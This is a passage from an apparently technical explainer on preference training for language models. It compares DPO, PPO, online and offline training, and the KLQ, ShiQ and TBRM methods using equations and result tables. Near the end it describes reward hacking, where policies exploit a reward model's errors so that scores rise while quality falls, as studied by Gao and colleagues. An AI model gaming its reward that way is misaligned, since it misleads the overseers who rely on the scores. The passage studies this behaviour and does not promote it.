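| (start) | B | 0.41 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
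| A | C | 0.60 | 0.51 | +0.09 |
| A | D | 0.40 | 0.51 | −0.11 |
| B | C | 1.00 | 0.41 | +0.59 |
| B | D | 0 | 0.41 | −0.41 |

The advantages in BC add up to 0.54, its implicit reward, and C accounts for nearly all of it. Summing the advantages along a completion cancels every value V except the one at the start, which equals β log Z(x) and is the same for both completions in a pair. The values cancel because the chosen token fully determines the next state. In a negotiation, the other speaker's reply is random, so the values no longer cancel exactly.

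DPO needs suitable comparisons to assign credit correctly. Comparing BC with BD gives no information about B, because B's log-ratio is the same in both completions and cancels in the loss. When two completions share no tokens, DPO raises the log-probability of every token in the winner with the same weight, including any bad ones. It can separate good tokens from bad ones only over many comparisons, and only if the network generalises well.

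Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job from an entry-level position to a management one. The token-level rewards picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere. This evidence is encouraging but only qualitative. Successful credit assignment doesn't follow from the mathematics alone, since any language model is optimal for some reward, and the data determine how close that reward is to the true one.

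The token-level view also implies that searching for a likely completion under the DPO model amounts to searching for one with a high reward. Beam search with five beams, which keeps the five most probable partial texts at each step, raised the model's win rate on summaries by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell.

### What the comparisons leave open

DPO's loss is an average over recorded pairs of completions, so training needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to those completions. Unlike PPO, DPO doesn't sample new completions from the policy and evaluate them during training.

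Suppose the dataset contains only comparisons of BC with BD. A policy that writes BC 1.85% of the time, BD 1% and the worthless AE the remaining 97% still has a loss of 0.31 when BC wins, the same as the optimal policy. The loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of BC and BD, so the probability of AE doesn't affect it. PPO would generate AE and apply a KL penalty to it. If the reference model gave AE a probability of 1 in 10,000, the penalty would be about 4.6 per completion, far more than any reward in the example.

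*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example with three possible answers. It proves that every policy PPO could reach from the same comparisons also minimises the DPO loss, as do some policies that PPO could not reach. The researchers then trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. Both DPO and a separate reward model overrated some responses missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23, whereas the KL penalty limited the effect of this error in PPO.

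In practice, DPO starts from the reference model and stops long before it reaches a result like the 97% example. It still moves probability away from recorded answers. The implicit reward, averaged over the reference model's completions, starts at 0 and ends at −β KL(π_ref ‖ π*), which is −0.11 in the example. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first. Those answers are then typical of the reference model, so DPO lowers their probability on average and raises that of answers outside the dataset.

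Online training also depends on coverage, because its reward model learns from the same comparisons and training can't reinforce an answer the policy never samples. But when the policy starts producing new kinds of text, online training soon scores them and applies a KL penalty, whereas an offline dataset must already cover every kind of text that training might make more likely.

### PPO and DPO on the same preferences

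The first comparisons, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, favoured DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%. Human raters preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. The PPO models may have been weak, though. For dialogue, the researchers couldn't find settings at which a publicly released PPO model beat an untuned Pythia model.

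Xu and colleagues spent more effort on PPO and got the opposite result. In one experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels answers for both helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
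| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs in which both answers are unsafe | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

Fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers from the dataset brought it closer to the comparison data and raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points. Iterated DPO instead brings the data closer to the model by training in each round on new answers that the latest policy writes and a reward model labels. This method matched PPO on safety but not on helpfulness.

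The gap was wider on programming problems, where tests determine which answers are correct. The table shows the share of problems that the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved. On APPS, the model gets five attempts per problem. On CodeContests, it writes 1,000 programs per problem and submits ten that pass the public tests.

| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
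|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | – | – | – | 0% |
| Iterated DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

A model trained with DPO on the correct and incorrect programs supplied with CodeContests wrote meaningless code. Poor coverage is a likely cause, but iterated DPO also did worse than fine-tuning, so there may be others. PPO with batches of 64 and no advantage whitening solved only 18% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as the fine-tuned model. Adding whitening, larger batches and a slowly updated reference model raised this to 44.4%. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, even the improved PPO did slightly worse than fine-tuning.

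Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. They trained TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on five preference datasets with at most 60,908 comparisons each, and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It led by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning but trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety came almost entirely from one training dataset, conversations from the Chatbot Arena website, with which PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3.

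The choice of data affected scores more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 with the worst dataset to 61.0 with the best, compared with 56.8 for the model before preference training. On the best dataset, PPO reached 62.2, or 62.8 with a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

PPO can also learn from prompts that have no labelled answers. When Ivison and colleagues used their large reward model with prompts from the GSM8K training set, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% to 62%. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mixture did not improve the overall average.

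### Five explanations for the gap

PPO and DPO differ in their losses as well as their data, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of fresh samples. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss, IPO, for both online and offline training. IPO is a relative of DPO that trains the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target.

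The experiments covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled every dataset in place of human labellers. Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly. Online training first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then used it to label text from the current policy. The main policies had 770 million parameters.

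At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally won more often against a fixed opponent, as judged by the large preference model. Its best result was also higher on all four tasks, although the margin was small for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Offline training had the advantage of a search over learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths, while online training used one configuration throughout. Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations:

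- **Coverage.** They saved everything an online run had generated, shuffled it, and trained offline on the result. This helped little, except on Chatbot Arena. In the original order, the same data reproduced the online run, and a small amount of shuffling did no harm.
- **Quality of the answers.** Training offline on pairs written by the final online policy gave only a slight improvement over the starting model. The new policy was much worse than the one that had written its data.
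- **Accuracy at ranking pairs.** The small preference models ranked 70% to 90% of training pairs correctly, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. But better ranking didn't go with better writing. Online policies ranked less than half of the recorded pairs correctly and still wrote better answers.
- **The type of loss.** They replaced IPO with plain fine-tuning on the better answer in each pair. The gap remained on most tasks.
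- **Model size.** Policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap, but slowly.

The shuffled dataset contained all the right text, but much of it came at the wrong time. Early in training, the policy was trained on pairs that only a later version would generate, and late in training on pairs it had moved away from. Coverage of the policy's current choices seems to be what matters. Coverage explained more of the gap in two other tests. With plain fine-tuning as the loss, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training, and with larger policies they closed much of the gap on two of three tasks.

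The one reliable way Tang and colleagues found to improve an offline dataset was to have the starting model write at least one answer in each pair. Widening the difference in quality between the two answers didn't help by itself. They used small T5 models, so their experiments can't show how large the gap between offline and online training would be for current models.

### How fresh the samples need to be

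Experiments with a larger model suggest that training need not be fully online. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and varied how often they refreshed the copy of the model that generates text with the latest parameters. Offline DPO used only text from the model before training. Online DPO refreshed the copy after every update, and semi-online DPO did so after every 5, 10 or 100 updates. They also trained the model with fully on-policy GRPO for comparison.

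A program checked answers to the mathematics problems, and each DPO pair combined a correct answer with an incorrect one. For general requests, a reward model scored the answers, and each pair combined the best with the worst. The table gives accuracy on Math500 and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by GPT-4.

| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
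| Before training | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | no refresh | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58–59% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58–59% | 75.2% |

On mathematics, all the methods with refreshed data beat offline DPO, and the differences among them are within the margin of error. On general requests, refreshing the data raised DPO's win rate by 25 to 30 points. The offline pairs came from the starting model, the kind of data that Tang and colleagues recommend, so starting close to the policy was not enough to match online training. The results also make it less likely that DPO's loss caused its poor performance in 2024. Spangher and colleagues also gave DPO new comparisons during training, and it ranked high in their benchmark.

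Training on fresh samples can also make better use of a limited number of scores. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compares online and offline DPO on a protein structure model, scoring each predicted structure from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches the target. The two methods did about equally well with 100 scored samples, but with 1,000, online DPO reached an average score of 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many samples it had. The test used a single protein, so it is only suggestive for text.

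At least one result clearly favors offline training. *CroCo* (2026), which applies preference training across languages, reports that offline DPO gained about 0.6 over its baseline within 200 steps, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and was less stable. The paper attributes this to online training exploiting biases in the reward model, whereas offline training uses the reward model only once, to label text it can judge more reliably. Using an external reward model can't be the whole reason, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used one and online DPO did far better. How well the reward model scores the policy's new text probably matters more. Researchers have proposed pessimistic versions of DPO to guard against errors in the reward model.

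Recent work increasingly treats the difference between offline and online training as one of degree. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places online preference training between offline DPO and full reinforcement learning, and notes that this method is still limited by what the policy writes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves, in a simplified mathematical setting, that developers can design the first offline dataset so that all later rounds have nearly the best possible coverage. Combining a good initial dataset with regular refreshes may therefore work best.

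### The case for DPO

DPO keeps two networks in memory instead of PPO's four and generates no text during training. Ivison and colleagues, whose results favour PPO, agree that DPO is cheaper, faster and easier to engineer. Scoring 0.7 points lower than PPO on average may be acceptable, especially if the developer spends the savings on better comparisons.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defends offline training for prototypes and for teams with limited resources. It also argues that some known weaknesses come from DPO's particular loss, and that other offline losses, including its own, could avoid them. Tang and colleagues' results count against the idea that a new loss would be enough to close the gap with online training, since the gap appeared with both losses they tried.

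Online DPO loses much of DPO's efficiency advantage because it needs new text and something to score it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a partial solution in which the model grades its own answers on a five-point scale, so no separate reward model is needed. DPO's remaining advantage over GRPO, which also has no critic, is that it tolerates older samples. Its loss doesn't depend on which policy wrote the pair, so it needs no probability ratios to correct for the samples' age. If the generating model's parameters are refreshed only every 100 updates, many machines can generate text in parallel without waiting for the latest ones. However, Lanchantin and colleagues note that no theorem guarantees that a lower DPO loss means a higher expected reward.

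## Reading the model's logits as action values: KLQ, ShiQ and TBRM

DPO compares two completions of the same prompt so that the unknown value of the prompt cancels. Three methods from 2025 learn that value instead, which lets them train on single completions with numerical rewards. KLQ (KL-regularised Q-learning) adds a value output to the language model. ShiQ (Shifted-Q) and TBRM (trajectory Bellman residual minimization) need no extra output because they compute the value from the model's logits.

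### The soft Bellman equation

The token-level reading of DPO relied on two equations for the best achievable values under a KL penalty:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

These lines together form the soft Bellman equation. Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest action value as V, but here V lies between the average action value under the reference model and the maximum. For the text "B" in the two-token example, the average is 0.2 and the maximum is 1.0. V is 0.41 at β = 0.5 and 0.84 at β = 0.1. ILQL's expectile also lies between an average and the maximum, at a point set by τ rather than β.

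Weighting by the reference probabilities also limits the harm from overestimating a token's value. Suppose the reference model writes the worthless token E after A one time in a thousand, and the network estimates its value as 1.5. At β = 0.5, this error raises the value of the text "A" only from 0.510 to 0.513. At β = 0.1, it raises the value from 0.54 to 0.82, so overestimation becomes a problem again when the KL penalty is weak.

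As in that reading of DPO, the optimal policy satisfies

Q(s, a) = β log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) + V(s)

A network that gives token probabilities therefore also gives action values, once V is known, so Q-learning has the sensible starting point that DQN lacked. Training begins with the policy equal to the reference model, so the model initially writes text as good as the reference model's. Every log-ratio is zero at this point, so all candidate next tokens have the same value.

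### When Q-learning and policy gradients make the same update

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) showed that, with action values in this form, a gradient step on a Q-learning loss combines a policy-gradient step with a step that trains the critic. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) built KLQ on this result in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*.

The calculation is short. Suppose the policy has just written token a after text s, and a fixed target G estimates the reward to come, minus the KL charges on later tokens. Gradient descent on ½[Q(s, a) − G]² changes the parameters in the direction

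[G − V(s) − β log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s))] × [β ∇log π(a | s) + ∇V(s)]

The first bracket is the token's estimated advantage minus its KL penalty. Multiplying it by β ∇log π gives β times the policy gradient for the KL-penalised reward. Multiplying it by ∇V moves the critic towards the reward the policy actually received, minus the KL penalty.

The match requires new samples after every gradient step. Once the policy has changed, a policy gradient needs probability ratios, while the Q-learning loss still fits the same targets.

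### KLQ as a relative of PPO

Like PPO, KLQ alternates between generating completions with the current policy and training on them for several passes. Its only loss is the squared difference between Q and a target. Q includes the policy's log-probabilities, so minimizing this loss also updates the policy.

The target is a λ-return, which blends estimates in the same way as generalised advantage estimation:

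G_t = Q(s_t, a_t) + δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − Q(s_t, a_t)

The software computes G_t from the current network and then holds it fixed. At λ = 1, every term cancels except the final score and the KL penalties on later tokens. With smaller λ, the target depends more on V. Brown and colleagues rejected one-step targets because the reward model gives its score only at the last token.

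The example shows how this affects a good first token that the policy usually follows with a bad continuation. It assumes β = 0.5, λ = 1 and enough samples in each round to fit the average targets exactly.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value of A | – | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Fitted value of B | – | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Probability of B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Probability of C after B | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

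B's probability falls and then recovers, for the same reason it did under the policy gradient. After two rounds, the policy is exactly optimal for this β.

Brown and colleagues also prove a closer correspondence with PPO. Suppose the target lies only a fraction c of the way from the old value to the λ-return. The new policy is then proportional to

π_old^(1−c) π_ref^c exp(c G/β)

The same policy maximises a version of PPO's objective that replaces clipping with a penalty of weight β(1 − c)/c on the KL divergence from the previous policy and keeps the usual penalty on divergence from the reference model. One of the original versions of PPO uses such a penalty but measures the divergence in the opposite direction. The proof also assumes that each round minimises the loss exactly, which a few gradient steps on a large network don't do.

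All the experiments used c = 1, where the penalty on leaving the previous policy is zero. In the equivalent PPO, only the KL penalty towards the reference model would limit how far one round can move the policy. The small number of gradient steps per batch probably also limits this movement.

### What the KLQ experiments measured

Brown and colleagues compared KLQ with PPO on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. The policies were versions of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and each run lasted 75,000 episodes, or about five hours on four A100 GPUs. Most settings were defaults that other developers had tuned for PPO.

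The two methods reached similar rewards, though KLQ was sometimes slightly behind on dialogue. Their runs took about the same time. Both methods also traded reward against KL divergence similarly across the values of β tested, and the differences looked like noise.

GPT-4o mini then compared completions from the final policies and preferred KLQ's at every β tested on both datasets. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the test used only 32 prompts per dataset. The judge saw each pair of completions in both orders, so the 64 judgements at each β cover only 32 pairs. With 32 independent prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points. Every β also used the same prompts, so a chance preference for KLQ's answer to one prompt could recur across β values.

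The PPO implementation in this comparison whitens the advantages. KLQ has no equivalent step because one loss trains both the policy and V, though a suitable substitute might improve the method. When Brown and colleagues varied λ, KLQ also seemed to benefit from some bootstrapping, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues got the highest PPO reward at λ = 1, which means no bootstrapping.

Q-learning can reuse previously generated text, but KLQ does not, because Brown and colleagues considered text generation a minor constraint for language models. That may be true for short summaries, but in reasoning tasks with completions of thousands of tokens, generation can take much of the training time.

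### ShiQ's first change: sampling from the logits alone

Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues at Cohere (2025) designed *ShiQ* as a Q-learning method that could use old text and needed no value network. They started with the most direct approach, which treats the logits as the action values in the soft Bellman equation and minimises the squared gap between its two sides. They then made three changes to suit language models.

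The direct approach makes generation awkward. If the logits q are action values, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(a | s) exp(q(s, a)/β), so writing each token requires both the trained model and the reference model. The first change absorbs the reference model into new logits:

ℓ(s, a) = q(s, a)/β + log π_ref(a | s)

The optimal policy is now the ordinary softmax of ℓ. Once training ends, developers can discard the reference model and use standard sampling settings. The soft Bellman equation becomes

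β ℓ(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + β v(s′)

where v(s) = log Σ_a exp ℓ(s, a). This quantity is the overall level of the logits at a text, and it rises by 1 if every logit does.

### ShiQ's second change: starting from the reference model

If every reward were zero, the reference model would already be optimal, so training should not change it. But the reference model's logits don't satisfy the equation above. The two sides differ by β[v_ref(s′) − v_ref(s)], because pre-training doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits. Training would push these levels closer together, and since the same parameters also determine the probabilities, this could make the policy worse for no benefit.

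The second change measures everything relative to the reference model:

β[ℓ(s, a) − ℓ_ref(s, a)] = r(s, a) + β[v(s′) − v_ref(s′)]

When all rewards are zero, the starting model now satisfies the equation exactly. The left side serves as Q(s, a), and β[v(s) − v_ref(s)] serves as V(s). So the level of the logits, which doesn't affect what the model writes, stores the value of the text.

The table works this out for the text "B" at β = 0.5. The reference logits have an arbitrary level of 3.

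| | C | D | Level of the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference logit | 1.39 | 2.78 | 3.00 |
| Reference probability | 0.20 | 0.80 | |
| Action value, Q | 1.0 | 0 | |
| Optimal logit (reference + Q/β) | 3.39 | 2.78 | 3.82 |
| Optimal probability | 0.65 | 0.35 | |

The level rises by 0.82, and multiplying by β gives the correct value of 0.41.

### ShiQ's third change: equations that reach the end of the text

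The equation still links only neighbouring tokens, so a final score would reach the early tokens as slowly as it does in DQN.

Substituting the formula for Q into the soft Bellman equation gives

V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}) = r_t − β log(π(a_t | s_t)/π_ref(a_t | s_t))

Adding these equations from token t to the end cancels all the intermediate values. With a single score r(x, y) for the whole completion, what remains is

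V(s_t) = r(x, y) − β Σ_{k≥t} log(π(a_k | s_k)/π_ref(a_k | s_k))

ShiQ's loss is the squared difference between the two sides, summed over every starting position t, so a score at the end affects every token in a single update. The idea comes from path consistency learning, a 2017 method.

For an optimal policy, the equation holds for every completion the reference model can generate, whatever its source. ShiQ can therefore train on text from people, other models or old versions of the policy without probability ratios. It also accepts separate rewards at each step, each of which counts only towards the tokens before it.

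The proof that minimising the loss gives the optimal policy requires the dataset to include every completion that the reference model could write, which no text dataset does. Suppose the data for the example contain only BC and BD. The loss can be zero with B at its optimal probability of 0.45 and a prompt value of 0.46, but also with B at 0.90 and a prompt value of 0.12, because a lower prompt value offsets a higher probability for B. Without a completion that starts with A, there is no way to tell from the data which solution is optimal.

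Training needs two copies of the model, the policy and the reference. Clavier and colleagues left out a target network because a third large model would take too much memory.

### ShiQ on toy problems, preferences and tool use

The first test had three possible answers with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. The data came from two sources, which produced the worst answer with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9. ShiQ still converged to the optimal policy, as did contrastive policy gradient (CoPG), an earlier method that compares the rewards of two completions. DPO did not, but the simulated labeller always preferred the answer with the higher reward, which breaks DPO's Bradley-Terry assumption.

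The second test was a walk across a grid of 25 squares. With a single reward of 7 in the far corner, ShiQ, CoPG and DPO all learned to reach it. When the designers split the reward into 4 at an intermediate square and 3 in the corner, only ShiQ consistently collected both. ShiQ did better because it could match each reward to the part of the route that earned it. It did not have to discover the intermediate square, because half the training routes came from the optimal policy.

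For the language tests, Clavier and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. A reward model scored answers to 128 validation prompts. ShiQ and CoPG achieved similar rewards and KL divergences, and both covered a wider range of rewards than DPO or direct reward optimization (DRO), which trains a separate value network. ShiQ did not need labels showing which of two answers was better, so it suits data with one scored answer per prompt.

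ShiQ did best on BFCL-V3, a collection of tasks in which a model calls software functions over several turns and is scored on the outcome of the calls. It earned a higher reward than CoPG and a multi-turn version of DPO, but only ShiQ used information about which turn each reward came from, and some of its lead may come from this extra detail. A policy gradient could use the same rewards, but the comparison did not include one.

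Clavier and colleagues acknowledge that they tested ShiQ on few benchmarks and only with fixed datasets. ShiQ also assumes a reliable reward model, and only the KL penalty protects it against that model's errors.

### TBRM: one equation for the whole completion

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, keep only the equation that starts at the prompt. TBRM's loss for a completion is

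loss = [v(x) − r(x, y)/β + Σ_t log(π(a_t | s_t)/π_ref(a_t | s_t))]²

Here v(x) is the level of the logits at the prompt. It corresponds to V(x)/β, so multiplying the contents of the bracket by β puts everything in units of reward. The loss is then zero when the value of the prompt plus β times the summed log-ratio equals the reward. The optimal policy at β = 0.5 satisfies this for all four completions in the example:

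| Completion | Value of the prompt | β × summed log-ratio | Total = reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.463 | +0.137 | 0.6 |
| AD | 0.463 | −0.063 | 0.4 |
| BC | 0.463 | +0.537 | 1.0 |
| BD | 0.463 | −0.463 | 0 |

Unlike ShiQ, TBRM does not subtract the reference model's level at the prompt. Its experiments used β = 0.002, so if a correct answer earns 1, the reward term is 500 on the scale of the logits and the arbitrary starting level hardly matters. But such a small β also means that v(x) has to rise a long way, to about 499 in the exact solution for a question that the reference model answers correctly half the time. Until then, v(x) is too low a baseline, and correct answers change the probabilities much more than wrong ones do.

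Methods in this family differ mainly in how they handle the value of the prompt. DPO and IPO cancel it by taking the difference between two completions. DRO trains a second network to estimate it. Yuan and colleagues describe a method from the developers of the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 that estimates it from the rewards of several completions, but they question how accurate the estimate is when the policy generating the completions is far from optimal. TBRM learns the value along with the policy, so it needs only one completion per prompt.

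Learning the prompt's value from one completion can be noisy. In runs on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, TBRM's loss oscillated without a clear downward trend. It fell more steadily when most of the loss came from the difference between a completion's residual (the contents of the bracket) and the average residual of the other completions for the same prompt. The prompt's value cancels in this difference, as in DPO. The model had only 0.5 billion parameters and was trained for at most about 200 updates, so these runs are weak evidence about larger models.

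### What the convergence theorem assumes

Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM can approach the optimal policy using data from any behaviour policy. Apart from constants and logarithms, the shortfall in reward minus KL penalty is at most

√(H M (β² e + H² d/N))

H is the number of tokens in a completion, N is the number of completions, d is the number of parameters, and e is the amount by which the loss after training exceeds its minimum. M measures the mismatch between the data and the policies the network can represent. It is large when one of those policies often generates text that is rare in the data.

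The proof assumes that the network can represent the optimal values exactly and that its logits are bounded and change smoothly with the parameters. It also assumes that the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next text. These assumptions don't guarantee that gradient descent will make e small, which is hard to ensure for a deep network.

M depends on how often each state and action occur, not on the product of probability ratios over a whole sequence. This makes a large difference for a robot, since many sequences of movements end in the same position, but little difference for a language model, whose state contains every token so far. The probability of reaching a given text is a product over all its tokens, so the mismatch can still grow exponentially with length.

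The bound is also far too loose to predict results. Even with perfect coverage, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes 2,048 tokens would need more than 10^19 completions to bring the bound below 1. The theorem is better evidence that the loss has the right solution than that training on a practical amount of old data will reach it.

### TBRM on mathematics problems

Yuan and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math on about 17,400 competition problems with whole-number answers. Each update used 128 prompts and completions of up to 2,048 tokens. TBRM and PPO used one completion per prompt, and TBRM was also run with four to match GRPO. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the averages cover six benchmarks.

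| Method | Completions per prompt | AIME 2024, 7B | MATH500, 7B | Average, 7B | Average, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10.6 | 67.4 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 25.4 | 76.4 | 41.9 | 32.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 24.1 | 78.6 | 42.9 | 33.8 |
| GRPO | 4 | 28.9 | 79.8 | 44.1 | 34.6 |
| TBRM | 4 | 30.5 | 79.8 | 45.4 | 35.3 |

TBRM had the higher average score in each matched comparison, but its leads over GRPO were small: 1.3 points with the larger model and 0.8 with the smaller one. Each 2024 AIME score averages 32 attempts, but the test has only 30 problems, so 1.6 points there is about half a problem. PPO did better than TBRM on that test with the larger model, and GRPO did better on two of the six benchmarks with the smaller one. Without repeated runs, it's hard to know how much of the difference is due to chance.

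TBRM's savings in time and memory are clearer. With one completion per prompt, it took 22.5% less time than PPO and used 33% less memory, mostly because it has no critic. With four completions, it needed about as much time and memory as GRPO, which has no critic either. One-completion TBRM ran 3.1 times as fast per update as GRPO and scored about a point lower on average. This may be the most useful result for a developer with limited computing power, although a test of GRPO or RLOO with two completions would show how much of the speed comes from generating less text.

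Training with TBRM also produced behavior seen in R1-Zero. The smaller model's completed answers grew longer during training with DeepSeek's prompt format, and TBRM's models checked their work and went back to correct mistakes.

None of these runs tested TBRM on old data. The policy wrote new completions before every update, and under that condition the gradient of TBRM's loss has a familiar form. Each update moves the parameters in proportion to

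[r(x, y)/β − Σ_t log(π(a_t | s_t)/π_ref(a_t | s_t)) − v(x)] × [∇log π(y | x) + ∇v(x)]

The first part is REINFORCE on the reward minus the KL penalty, with v(x) as the baseline, and the second part trains the baseline. On fresh samples, TBRM is therefore a policy gradient with a learned baseline for each prompt, and the mathematics results compare this with PPO and GRPO. TBRM gives every token in a completion the same weight, as GRPO does, so it assigns credit to individual tokens only by comparing many completions.

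### How much Q-learning is left

The new methods keep little of DQN's machinery of one-step targets, maxima and target networks.

| | DQN | KLQ | ShiQ | TBRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values come from | a network's outputs | log-ratios and an extra output | logits | logits |
| Equations per completion | one per token | one per token | one per token | one |
| Each equation reaches | the next token | the end, with later terms shrunk by λ | the end | the end |
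| Separate target network | yes | no | no | no |
| Text used in tests | old and new | new | fixed dataset | new |
| Largest language model tested | 2 billion | 1 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion |

Of the three, KLQ is the closest to actor-critic methods such as PPO. It learns from text generated by the current policy, and its targets estimate how well that policy performs. However, its state value V is always the soft maximum of its action values, so with one-step targets it would be soft Q-learning.

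ShiQ and TBRM change both sides of the equation to bring them together, rather than holding the target fixed. This approach, called Bellman residual minimisation, dates from the 1980s and avoids one cause of the divergence that can affect DQN. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, fixed targets made the parameter w grow without limit. The gap between the estimate w and its target 2w is w, so gradient descent on the square of that gap takes w to its correct value of 0.

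The approach has its own weakness when the next state is random. Suppose that half the time a seller's question leads to a sale worth 1, and otherwise it leads to nothing, so its value is 0.5. Even with the correct values, the two sides differ by 0.5 every time. The learner can reduce the average squared gap by estimating values for the two outcomes that are closer together than the true ones. This problem doesn't arise when a model writes a single answer, but it could in a negotiation, where the other person's reply is unpredictable.

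The only part of Q-learning that ShiQ and TBRM keep is an equation for the best policy that holds on text from any source. In the example, training on a dataset in which D nearly always follows B still gives B the right value, as long as the dataset contains all four completions. A policy gradient that treated the same data as samples from the current policy would undervalue B. With fresh samples and one update per batch, this difference disappears, because TBRM then follows the policy gradient.

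The main reason to choose these methods over PPO or GRPO is therefore to train on old or recorded text. Only ShiQ's experiments used such text, and they compared ShiQ with other offline methods rather than with PPO or GRPO. The results for all three methods also come from the teams that invented them.

Path consistency learning, the source of ShiQ's multi-step equations, made the model worse in Google's benchmark of learning from human feedback. ShiQ's adjustment for the reference model's logits may solve part of the problem, but no one has yet run ShiQ on that benchmark.

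## When the reward model is wrong: over-optimisation and pessimism

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and a policy trained against it can find text that the model scores too highly. Past some point, the learned score keeps rising while the quality of the text falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. Ziegler and colleagues' strings of cheerful words were an early example. Such anecdotes don't show how much optimisation is too much, and measuring that with human judges would take very many labels.

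### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of human judges. They defined the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality of an answer, and used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. Gold scores take little compute, so the team could measure true quality throughout optimisation.

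They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, usually without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n needs no training, and its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fit two curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d (g − h d)

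PPO: gold score = d (g − h log d)

Here g sets the early gain and h sets the later harm. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = g/2h and returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(g/h − 1) and returns to zero at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues publish the coefficients only as plots, so the table uses illustrative round values of g = 1 and h = 0.25 for best-of-n, and g = 0.6 and h = 0.2 for PPO. The starting policy scores 0, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold score.

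| KL divergence | Answers per prompt (n) | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
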